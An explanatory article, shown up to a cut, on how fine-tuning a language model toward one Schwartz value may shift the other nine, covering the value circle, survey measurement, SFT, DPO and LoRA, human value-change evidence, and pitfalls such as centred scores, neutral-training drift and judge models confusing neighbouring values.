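# Fine-tuning language models on one Schwartz value and what happens to the other nine

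## What are the ten Schwartz values, and how is a model trained on one of them?

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published his theory of basic human values in 1992. It identifies ten values, which are broad goals that people live by, and describes which of them go together and which tend to conflict. Researchers who study large language models give them the questionnaire that psychologists use to measure these values in people. They also fine-tune models, which means training a finished model a little further, on text intended to raise or lower one of the ten values. That value is called the target value, and the other nine are the untargeted values.

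Values are more general than opinions. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes them as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Almost everyone cares to some degree about both safety and novelty, but people differ in which they put first when, for example, they are offered a risky job abroad.

### The ten values and their circle

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is also next to the first.

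| Value | What it is about | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | On the border between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
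| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation (same sector as Tradition) |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation (same sector as Conformity) |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
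| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The values are arranged in a circle according to whether acting on one helps or hinders the pursuit of another. Working for personal success tends to bring status too, so Achievement and Power lie side by side. It also tends to interfere with helping other people, so Achievement lies far from Benevolence. In general, the motives behind two values become less similar and more antagonistic as the distance between them on the circle grows. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The values next to the target are its neighbouring values, and those across the circle are its opposing values.

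The four groups form two opposing pairs. Openness to change, which emphasizes independence and new experience, opposes conservation, which emphasizes order, self-restriction and resistance to change. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, opposes self-transcendence, the concern for others' interests. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) note in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that it is closer to openness to change in about two thirds of samples.

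Tradition and Conformity share one sector because they have the same broad goal of deferring to outside expectations. In Conformity, these expectations come from people such as parents, teachers or bosses and can change, while in Tradition they come from religion and custom and are fixed. Schwartz (2022) puts Tradition at the outer edge of the sector because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side.

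The order of the values around the circle is approximate. Answers to the commonly used questionnaire often place Tradition next to Benevolence and Conformity next to Security, according to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey. In about half of the samples that Schwartz and colleagues reviewed for that questionnaire, Benevolence and Universalism had swapped places. They also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not always the one it conflicts with most. These differences affect how training results are interpreted. If training on Benevolence makes a model more conformist, the change is in a neighbouring value on the original circle, but in a value two places away in the other common ordering.

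Some studies of language models use a later version of the theory with 19 values, which Schwartz and colleagues made mostly by dividing the original ten. Benevolence becomes caring (devotion to the people in one's group) and dependability (being someone they can rely on). Universalism becomes concern for all people, care for nature, and tolerance. The later version also adds Face (protecting one's public image) and Humility. Researchers can roughly recover the original ten by merging neighbouring values. The choice of version affects which values count as untargeted. If a model is trained on caring alone, the other 18 values are untargeted, including dependability, which the ten-value version would count as part of the target.

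With 19 values, it is also natural to measure distance in steps around the circle. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, a study of how to detect values in written sentences, Yeste and Rosso (2026) spaced the 19 values evenly. They treated values one or two steps apart as compatible and values eight or nine steps apart (nine is the maximum) as conflicting. These cut-offs are a working choice and do not come from the theory.

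### From ratings to a value profile

The standard survey is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). An invented item for Benevolence might read, "It is important to her to notice when a friend is struggling. She drops what she is doing to help." Schwartz designed the descriptions to never name a value, so that respondents would reveal their values without having to think about values as a topic.

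The original PVQ has 40 items. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version, with three items for Universalism and two for each of the other values, and the version for the 19 refined values has 57 items, three per value. In all three, a value's score is the average of the ratings on its items. For example, if someone filling in the 21-item version rates the two Benevolence portraits 6 and 5, the two Power portraits 2 and 3, and the three Universalism portraits 5, 5 and 4, they score 5.5 on Benevolence, 2.5 on Power and about 4.7 on Universalism. Seven more averages complete the value profile, a list of ten numbers between 1 and 6. Researchers often then subtract the person's average rating over all items from each score to get centred scores.

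(One trap for anyone who reuses the data: the European Social Survey numbers its answers the other way round, with 1 for "very much like me". GESIS recommends reversing them first, so that a higher score means a more important value.)

Researchers can give a model the same questions with little adaptation. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, pasted all 57 items into one prompt and told the model to rate how similar it was to each person from 1 to 6, without explaining itself. When they gave the Llama models in their study one item at a time, the results did not differ significantly. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so they ran each version of the prompt 300 times. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used the 40-item version and repeated each prompt 100 times.

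Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements about the ten values instead of using the PVQ. They put each statement to the model in several wordings and took the most frequent rating. Others skip the survey and score what a model writes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had a second model read each piece of advice and rate how strongly it reflected each of the 19 values, again from 1 to 6.

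It is unclear what a profile means when a model produces it, because a model has no life of its own to compare with the portraits in the PVQ. Rozen and colleagues found that with the plain instructions, models gave inconsistent ratings to items about the same value. An early version of GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first among the 19 values and caring for close people eighteenth, whereas people on average rank caring first and obedience to rules sixteenth. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside a model, which seems appropriately cautious. A model's "Benevolence score" describes how it answers, and whether its other behaviour matches the score has to be tested separately.

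### Moving a model toward Benevolence

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form. The researcher collects prompts, writes the answer that the model should give to each, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. To train toward Benevolence, the researcher could use the invented item above as a prompt with "6" as the answer, along with many similar items. To lower a target value, Nie and colleagues set the rating to 1 for every statement about it. The example answers can also be arguments, stories or replies to a user.

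Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose a user asks whether to spend Saturday helping a friend move house or studying for an exam. For Benevolence, the preferred reply recommends helping the friend and the rejected reply recommends studying. Training then widens the gap between the probabilities of the two replies, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The standard formula, as it appears in *VA-DPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the emotional tone of generated text, comes to this for a single pair:

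loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p⁺ / p⁺₀) − log(p⁻ / p⁻₀) ] )

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and the rejected reply, and p⁺₀ and p⁻₀ are the probabilities that the frozen copy gives to them. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly a given change in the probabilities counts. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, uses a β of 0.1 in its experiments.

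At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to about 1.39 and the loss, with β at 0.1, falls to about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' changes in log-probability, it also falls if the preferred reply stays equally likely and the rejected one becomes less likely. A model can therefore improve on Benevolence pairs largely by learning which replies to avoid.

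While SFT and DPO determine what the model learns from, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which weights change. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, called the LoRA adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, or tables of numbers. For a matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W plus a scaled copy of their product BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, the size Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, adds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

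A Benevolence adapter can therefore be loaded and unloaded as needed. While it is loaded, the model gives the advice it learned from the Benevolence pairs, and unloading it restores the original model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the 19 values with DPO, and Nie and colleagues trained one for each target value with SFT. Separate adapters make it easier to study what training on one value does, because each starts from the same model and none inherits the effects of another. Training on one value can still affect other values, because the added weights influence every answer the model gives while the adapter is loaded, whatever the question is about.

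Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher puts an instruction before the question, and the effect lasts only while that instruction is in the model's input. For Benevolence, Yehudai and colleagues begin with "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values benevolence" and add a description of the value that mentions being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. Prompting is the obvious comparison for fine-tuning because it aims at the same result and requires no training. The two methods can also be combined, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested their adapters with and without a prompt that named the values to favour.

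### What happens to the other nine

If only one value is trained, which of the other nine move, and in which direction?

Suppose training raises a model's Benevolence score from 4.5 to 5.5. The other nine scores might stay the same, which would mean that developers can adjust one value at a time. Universalism might rise too while Power and Achievement fall, as one would expect from Schwartz's circle. All ten scores might rise because the model now tends to answer 6 regardless of the question. Or a few scores might change more because of the wording of the training examples than because of anything in Schwartz's theory. The Benevolence score would be the same in all four cases, but someone planning to use the model would need to respond differently to each.

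Some of these changes are expected. In the pair about the friend and the exam, the rejected reply expresses Achievement, so training on hundreds of similar pairs teaches the model to express less Achievement as well as more Benevolence. A lower Achievement score afterwards is therefore partly a direct result of the training data. Here, spillover means a change in an untargeted value that the training data does not directly teach.

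## What does research on people predict when one value becomes stronger?

Schwartz's circle supports the claim that, at any given time, people who give a value high priority tend to give its opposing values low priority. It also supports a claim about change within one person, that when a value becomes stronger, its neighbouring values rise too and its opposing values fall. Fine-tuning changes a single model, so only the claim about change directly predicts its effects.

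Two values can be correlated across people even if changing one in a person wouldn't change the other. Tall adults tend to weigh more than short ones, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Similarly, people who value Power might care less about Universalism because their upbringing shaped both values. Raising Power in an adult might then leave Universalism unchanged.

### How values go together across people

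Most of the evidence for the circle comes from comparing people. Schwartz's original study, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), used data from 20 countries and found the two dimensions of conflict that divide the circle into four groups. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates across respondents, then place the values on a flat map, with more correlated values closer together. When Schwartz and colleagues did this for the 19 refined values, with 6,059 people in 15 samples, the order largely matched the theory. The main exception was that Benevolence and Universalism swapped places in all 15 samples.

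The opposition between values can be weak, so someone who rates Power highly may also rate Universalism highly. In the studies reviewed in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009), neighbouring values tend to correlate positively, while opposing values have correlations that are negative or close to zero. Schwartz and colleagues found that the average correlation across all pairs of the 19 values was slightly positive (0.15 or 0.18, depending on the response scale), even after allowing for people's general tendency to give high ratings. The opposition is clearer in centred scores, which measure how important each value is to a person relative to their other values.

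### An experiment that raised some values

Maio and colleagues tested the claim about change directly. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each of the circle's four groups. They showed most of the students an invented ranking, presented as their university's average, that put one group's four values at the top. These students compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering account of people who hold the top four values, and explained in writing why students might prefer those values. A control group did a memory exercise instead.

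Everyone then ranked 16 values that the experiment had not mentioned. If the invented ranking had promoted "helpful" and "equality", for example, the new list contained "forgiving" and "social justice". The table shows how many places each group of values moved on average. A positive number means the group rose in importance. The averages leave out nine students who had become suspicious.

| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
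|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every condition the promoted group rose and the opposing group fell, while the two groups in between stayed close to the control group.

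Self-enhancement accounted for almost all of the fall that offset self-transcendence's rise of 2.34 places. Some fall was automatic, because a value can only rise in a ranking if others drop, but an even split would have lowered each of the other three groups by about 0.78 places. The invented rankings don't explain the difference either, since they gave the opposing values an average rank of 10.5 and the values in between an average of 10 or 11. So although the students were told what to put first, the conflict with the opposite group came from them.

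The experiment is a limited guide to training on one of the ten values. It promoted whole groups of values, so Benevolence and Universalism went up together, and the results don't show whether raising Benevolence alone would raise Universalism. Maio and colleagues also call the procedure heavy-handed. They measured its effects within the same session, and all participants were British students, most of them women.

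Four further experiments tested how people behaved after a value was brought to mind, without trying to change how important they thought it was. In the last one, 112 students memorized words related to Achievement, Benevolence or food. They then searched for hidden words in a grid, and the researcher asked how long they would help with future studies without pay. Students who had memorized the Achievement words found more hidden words than the control group, who had memorized the food words, and offered less time. Those who had memorized the Benevolence words offered more time than the control group and found somewhat fewer hidden words, though the difference in words found was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In two of the other experiments, on Security and Self-direction, the two value groups differed from each other, but neither differed from the control group at the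 conventional level of significance. Later attempts to replicate well-known priming effects on behaviour have often failed, so these results deserve less weight than the ranking experiment.

### Value change over months and years

Outside the laboratory, many things happen to a person at once, and some of them could strengthen opposing values. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) asked whether values still change in an orderly way. In four studies, they surveyed the same people twice and subtracted the earlier scores from the later ones. They then mapped the changes the way other researchers map the values themselves. If the theory is right, values whose scores rise and fall together should end up side by side.

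To test this, they compared the best possible map with one that had to keep the circle's four groups separate. The last two columns of the table give each map's misfit, where 0 is perfect, 0.10 is good and 0.20 is fair. If the two values are close, the map that follows the theory fits the data almost as well as the best possible one.

| People surveyed | Time between surveys | Misfit, free map | Misfit, map with the four groups |
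|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 first-year students in Britain | About a year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 first-year students in Britain | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | About 2 years | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The four groups fit well in three of the studies and less well over three months. Bardi and colleagues conclude that when a value rises, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting values fall.

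Pairs of neighbouring values followed the theory less reliably than the broad pattern did. Universalism tended to change in the opposite direction to Self-direction, its neighbour on the circle. Over three months, Stimulation and Hedonism, also neighbours, tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.26). Among the Australian adults, concern for social justice and peace moved slightly with Security, although the theory places them far apart. The circle's two main dimensions accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in the changes.

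Three of the four studies used centred scores, and centring by itself moves the other values slightly in the opposite direction when one value changes. If someone's Benevolence score rises by one point and nothing else changes, their average over the ten values rises by 0.1, so the centred scores of the other nine all fall by 0.1. Bardi and colleagues reply that this can't explain why the falls are concentrated among the conflicting values. I think they are right, but centring still makes the size of the falls harder to interpret.

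These studies observed people without intervening, so they also can't show that a change in one value caused the others to change. Starting university, for example, might raise Power and lower Benevolence independently. Bardi and colleagues suggest how one change could lead to another, using the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. If Conformity and Self-direction have both become more important to the employee, every such request brings them into conflict, and in time one of them becomes less important. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues report evidence consistent with this idea in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, which found that children's and adolescents' values tend to change later if they are inconsistent with one another.

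### Turning the circle into numbers

To compare a trained model with the theory, we need a prediction for every value. A simple one uses the cosine, which is 1 at the target, falls with distance, passes through zero a quarter of the way round and reaches −1 on the far side. If the ten values are evenly spaced, each step around the circle is 36 degrees, and

predicted shift = A × cos(36° × k)

Here A is the shift in the target value, which is negative if training lowers that value, and k is the number of steps from the target by the shorter route. For k from 0 to 5, the cosine is 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1.

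Maio and colleagues note that the ten values' correlations with other measures often follow a wave like this, so the shape is a reasonable choice. It is still an idealisation, because the values are not evenly spaced. The same approach works for the 19 refined values, where each step is about 19 degrees and the predicted shift changes sign between the fourth and fifth steps.

The table applies the formula to two cases, using the order of the original circle. The shifts in each column add up to zero, so they are predictions about centred scores.

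| Value | Power raised by 1 | Security lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | −0.81 | +1.00 |
| Stimulation | −0.31 | +0.81 |
| Hedonism | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Achievement | +0.81 | −0.31 |
| Power | +1.00 | −0.81 |
| Security | +0.81 | −1.00 |
| Conformity | +0.31 | −0.81 |
| Tradition | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Benevolence | −0.81 | +0.31 |
| Universalism | −1.00 | +0.81 |

Raising Power should therefore raise Achievement and Security and lower Universalism and Benevolence. Lowering Security should lower Power and Conformity and raise Self-direction, Stimulation and Universalism.

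The signs and rough order of the predicted shifts matter more than their exact sizes. The formula predicts that Universalism falls by as much as Power rises, which resembles what Maio and colleagues found for whole groups of values. But their experiment only compared groups that were the same, opposite or in between, so its results don't distinguish a cosine from other curves with similar values at those points. Compatible values changed only slightly in the long-term studies, so a cautious forecast would keep the pattern and shrink all nine untargeted shifts by the same factor.

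Small predicted shifts can also change sign if the values are spaced differently on the circle. If Tradition and Conformity share one position, as they do in Schwartz's diagram, there are nine positions, 40 degrees apart. Raising Power by 1 then raises Tradition by 0.17 instead of lowering it by 0.31, and lowering Security by 1 lowers Benevolence by 0.17 instead of raising it by 0.31. A model that moved opposite to the prediction on one of these values would therefore be little evidence against the theory.

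The formula predicts a large fall in Self-direction when Power rises, but Maio and colleagues found no significant change in openness to change when they promoted self-enhancement. They promoted Achievement along with Power, and Achievement is closer to the openness side, so their finding doesn't quite contradict the formula. Even so, I trust this prediction less than the predicted falls in Universalism and Benevolence.

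### Lowering a value

Under the formula, lowering a value has exactly the opposite effect of raising it, so its neighbours fall and its opposing values rise. This matters because several experiments train models to weaken the target value.

Neither of these studies of change in people tested whether the symmetry holds. All four value conditions in the ranking experiment promoted values. Bardi and colleagues analyzed rises and falls together, so a strong effect of rising values could hide a weak effect of falling ones. Maio and colleagues suggest that strengthening benevolent values or weakening achievement values could reduce discrimination, but the claim about weakening assumes the symmetry.

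This prediction may not hold, because a person who stops worrying about safety might develop a taste for adventure or might care less about both. In the second case, their raw score for Security would fall, but their raw score for Stimulation would not rise.

Centred scores can hide this difference. If Security falls by one point and nothing else changes, the centred scores of the other nine values all rise by 0.1. The theory predicts a rise in the opposing values, but it predicts a fall in Security's neighbours, such as Conformity and Power. A fall in these neighbours is therefore better evidence for the circle than a small rise in the opposing values. Similarly, when training raises a value, centring lowers the scores of the other nine, so a rise in its neighbours is better evidence than a small fall in the opposing values.

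## When does a change in an untargeted value count as spillover?

Researchers have to rule out other explanations before they count a change in an untargeted value as spillover. Suppose they train a model toward Power and its Universalism score then falls. The value circle predicts this fall, but the training examples may also have taught the model to rate Universalism low, or the fall may come from centring the scores. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might have lowered Universalism too. If another model judges the replies, it may mistake one value for another.

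### Three ways to treat the other nine values

An invented survey item for Universalism reads, "It is important to him that people in distant countries get a fair chance." Before training, the model rates its similarity to this person as 5. To raise Power, the researchers train the model on many portraits of people who value Power, with "6" as the answer. The researchers can treat the Universalism item in three ways.

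Training data can set a level for each of the other nine values. If the chosen profile is 6 for Power and 2 for everything else, an item measuring Universalism appears in the data with "2" as the answer. Universalism then falls because the model was trained to score it low. Achievement falls for the same reason, although it is next to Power on Schwartz's circle and would be expected to rise. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) used this design to give models the value profiles of groups of Europeans.

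When the training data prescribe a level for each value, the useful evidence of spillover is the gap between each score and its prescribed level. Suppose the data prescribe 6 for both Power and Universalism, and Universalism repeatedly reaches only 4.5 while Achievement reaches its prescribed level. That would suggest a conflict between Power and Universalism that did not come from the data. Profiles taken from real people rarely allow this test because they already tend to follow Schwartz's circle.

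The second option is to hold the other values at baseline. The item then appears with "5", the answer the model already gave, so the data train against spillover. Nie and colleagues built their survey data this way, although they lowered the target value instead of raising it. If Universalism stays at 5, that is weak evidence that the two values are independent in the model, because the training may have kept it there. If Universalism moves, it does so despite the training. The training examples also hold it in place only for similar questions, and don't fix how much weight the model gives it when someone asks for advice.

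Keeping untargeted values unchanged is harder with DPO, which Nie and colleagues tested for comparison. To discourage unintended shifts in the nine untargeted values, they used a statement affirming each value as the preferred text and one opposing it as the rejected text. But training on such pairs raises the untargeted values instead of keeping them where they were.

Finally, the researchers can leave the other values free by training the model only on Power portraits. If Universalism then falls, no training answer taught the model to lower it. Only this design directly tests the prediction from research on people.

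Leaving the other values completely free is difficult because most texts express several values at once. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 traits of AI replies, such as empathy and honesty. They used a Llama model to check the training replies for these traits, and it found an average of 5.3 per reply.

Preference pairs add a further problem because the rejected reply also expresses values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their training pairs from scenarios in which two values from different higher-order groups conflict. In a pair for Power, the rejected reply might express Universalism or Self-direction, but its main value would not be Achievement, which is in the same group as Power. Training on such pairs teaches the model to avoid conflicting values more often than compatible ones, which is part of the pattern the circle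 predicts. The test would be fairer if the rejected replies expressed all the other values equally often.

### Raw and centred scores

Centring lowers the other nine scores whenever training raises only the target. For example, a model might start with a raw score of 4 on all ten values, each measured by the same number of survey items. If training raises only Power, to 6, the mean rises to 4.2 and the other nine centred scores each fall by 0.2, whether the value is close to Power, like Achievement, or opposed to it, like Universalism.

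The table compares this case with two others in which Power also rises from 4 to 6. All the numbers are invented.

| Change in the other nine raw scores | Achievement, raw | Achievement, centred | Universalism, raw | Universalism, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| All rise by 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.15 | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| Achievement and Security rise by 0.5; Benevolence and Universalism fall by 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

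In the second row, the model may have become more inclined to agree with any portrait. The same nine values rise in the raw scores and fall in the centred scores. Both results are correct, because raw scores measure how strongly the model endorses a value and centred scores measure its priority relative to the others.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults were given a dilemma, and most of them discussed it with a chatbot. Those who did had lower centred scores for self-transcendence afterwards. Their raw scores had fallen by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, depending on the chatbot, while their average rating over all items had risen by 0.07 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that participants had not reported a comparable decline in concern for others.

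Centring subtracts the same amount from every value, so it cannot change the gap between two of them. In the first two rows of the table, Achievement and Universalism move together on both raw and centred scores. In the third row, Achievement rises one point relative to Universalism on both. Comparing neighbouring values with opposing ones therefore avoids the problem, although the raw scores are still needed to show which of them moved.

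The ends of the rating scale can distort this comparison. If a model already scores 5.9 on Universalism, training it toward Benevolence can hardly raise Universalism further, even if the two values are closely connected.

### Signed and absolute change

Training a model separately on each of the ten values produces 90 changes in untargeted values. Averaging these changes, with or without their signs, doesn't show whether they follow Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values rising and opposing values falling. Suppose a neighbouring value rises by 0.5 and an opposing value falls by 0.5. The average signed change is zero, even though both values changed. The average absolute change is 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 if both values had risen, or if the neighbouring value had fallen and the opposing value had risen.

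Nie and colleagues report the average absolute change in the ratings of all statements about untargeted values. This measure suits their aim of leaving the rest of the profile unchanged, but it also counts random variation. If half the ratings for a value rise by one point and the other half fall by one point, the value's score stays the same, but the average absolute change is 1.

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026), a study of how aligning a model with one value affects the others, uses two measures, only one of which keeps the direction of change. That measure divides the average shift in each untargeted value by the size of the change in the target. If Power is the target and rises by 0.8 while Universalism falls by 0.4, Universalism scores −0.5. This lets researchers compare strong and weak interventions, but the result is unstable when the target hardly changes. In one of the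 study's prompting tests, the target, Security, changed by only 0.02, so a shift of 0.05 in another value would score 2.5.

Their other measure correlates the shifts in every pair of values across test scenarios, then combines the squared correlations. A pair that moves in opposite directions (−0.6) therefore counts as much as a pair that moves together (+0.6). Chen and Shen treat any unintended coordination as a problem, so they don't need the sign, but testing the circle requires it.

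A better summary uses the positions of the values. Rahman and colleagues placed the four higher-order groups a quarter-turn apart, then calculated the size and direction of the overall movement around the circle and the share of the change that fitted such a movement. After the chatbot conversations, that share was at least 99 per cent, and the movement was toward self-enhancement and openness to change. With only four groups, though, even random changes often fit fairly well, and the share in the control group was 75 per cent.

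Researchers could apply the same method to a trained model's nine untargeted values together, but they should leave out the target. Otherwise, if the target were Power, a large rise in Power alone would look as if the whole profile had moved toward Power.

### Value drift after neutral training

Even training unrelated to values can change a model's value scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, fine-tuned three models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine and law, and found that the models' measured values shifted sharply.

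To measure this, they used 60 questions on four cultural dimensions: traditional or secular outlook, survival or self-expression, individualism or collectivism, and gender roles. Each model answered every question 20 times. GPT-4o then compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and decided which was, for example, more individualistic. A model's score on a dimension is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the model's answer.

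In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows each model's accuracy on a mathematics test and its drift, meaning how far its values moved from those of the original model.

| Model | Value drift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.119 | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.077 | 52.2% | 57.7% |

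The underlying scores run from 0 to 1, so the drift is probably about 8 to 12 percentage points. It doesn't measure direction, and it can't be converted into points on the PVQ because the four dimensions are not Schwartz's values. The original models have a drift of zero by definition, but testing the same model twice would probably give a figure above zero, so random variation may account for some of the drift.

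Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to biases hidden in the training data. It could also occur because models trained on worked solutions write differently and GPT-4o interprets the new style as a change in values. Either way, a study that reports a change in Universalism after training a model toward Power has to show that training on other text would not have caused the same change.

The usual solution is to train a second copy of the model, called a control, in the same way but on data that don't target the value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how a control can change the estimate. The unmodified model, Qwen3.5-9B, complied with 13 per cent of harmful requests, and a copy trained on harmful data complied with 38 per cent, a difference of 25 points. But a control trained on data with no harmful examples complied with 21 per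 cent. Fine-tuning itself may therefore account for about 8 of the 25 points, although the test was small and a difference of that size could be chance.

The choice of neutral data also matters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on two ordinary instruction datasets, then asked it about immigration. After training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer was 0.38 higher. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it was only 0.01 higher, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The starting model had no instruction training, so it may change more easily than a finished one. Even so, subtracting the effect of one dataset would give a very different result from subtracting the effect of the other.

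The best control is a model trained on data that matches the real training data in everything except the target value. Nie and colleagues trained their control on the same survey questions, with the model's own ratings left unchanged. The two sets of training data differ only in the answers about the target, so the question format and the amount of training cannot explain a difference between the models.

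Training on several targets provides another check. Arora and colleagues found that training on any of their 15 traits made models use more human-like language. An effect that appears with every target is unlikely to come from a special connection with one of them. If Benevolence rises by 0.3 after training on Universalism and by 0.3 after training on Power, the first rise is not evidence that Benevolence and Universalism are linked.

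### Judges that confuse neighbouring values

Researchers often use another language model to score what a model writes. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognize the ten Schwartz values. Models ranked the three values that each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed most clearly, with 100 texts selected for each value. Across the 20 models that gave reliable output, the first choice was correct for 68.3 per cent of the texts, and the correct value was among the three for 89.2 per cent. The best model's first choice was correct for 85.9 per cent.

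In 50.9 per cent of the errors, the models chose a value next to the correct one. If the errors had depended only on how often each model uses each label, the figure would have been 24.4 per cent. The models chose an opposing value in only 6.4 per cent of the errors. The table lists the main confusions. In most of them, the models mostly mistook one value for the other and less often the reverse.

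| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

These errors can look like spillover. Suppose training toward Universalism raises the number of replies that express it from 10 in 100 to 40 in 100 and doesn't change Benevolence. At the error rate in the table, the judge would count about 9 of the 30 additional replies as Benevolence. The results would then show the rise in a neighbouring value that the circle predicts, even without any spillover. The same increase in Benevolence would add only about one false Universalism reply. If training on Universalism seems to raise Benevolence but training on Benevolence has little effect on Universalism, the judge is a likely cause.

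Judges rarely confuse opposing values, so their errors are more likely to produce a false rise in a neighbour than a false fall in an opposing value. When training raises the target, centring is more likely to produce a false fall than a false rise. If raw scores rise for the neighbours and also fall for the opposing values, it is therefore harder to attribute the pattern to judge error or centring.

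The same confusions can affect the training data if a model selects the texts. From a pool with equally many texts for each value, a model with these error rates would put about 30 Universalism texts into the Benevolence set for every 82 real Benevolence texts. Training on that set would teach Universalism directly, even if the researchers believed they had not targeted it.

The error rates may not apply to other studies. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values and treated one value per text as correct, whereas some judges receive definitions and score every value separately. Some of the errors reflect real overlap between values, since two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts. But the researchers kept only texts on which two labelling models had agreed, so ordinary text may be harder to judge.

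Models used as judges also differ widely in the mistakes they make. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, misclassified 80 per cent of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. Researchers who use a judge therefore need to test the one they use on texts that people have labelled. Survey answers avoid this problem because the surveyed model gives a number that nobody has to interpret.

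## What happens after training on arguments that express one value?

Studies that train models on Schwartz-labelled arguments have so far set a target level for all ten values, even when they aimed to strengthen only one. Their results show how closely a model matches those targets, but very little about how strengthening one value affects the other nine.

The approach began with the Value Injection Method, which Kang and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted to predict how groups of people would answer survey questions without running another survey, so they fine-tuned a language model on a group's value profile and asked it the questions. The method trains the model on two tasks, producing arguments and rating them. They knew of no earlier method for training human values into a language model. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering models by values, cites their method among work that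 injects values to improve prediction and control.

### Arguments with value labels

Both tasks use a public collection of arguments called Touché23-ValueEval. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes its 9,324 arguments. Each has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. In one, the conclusion is that the Olympic Games should be abolished, the stance is against, and the premise is that the Games strengthen friendship between nations.

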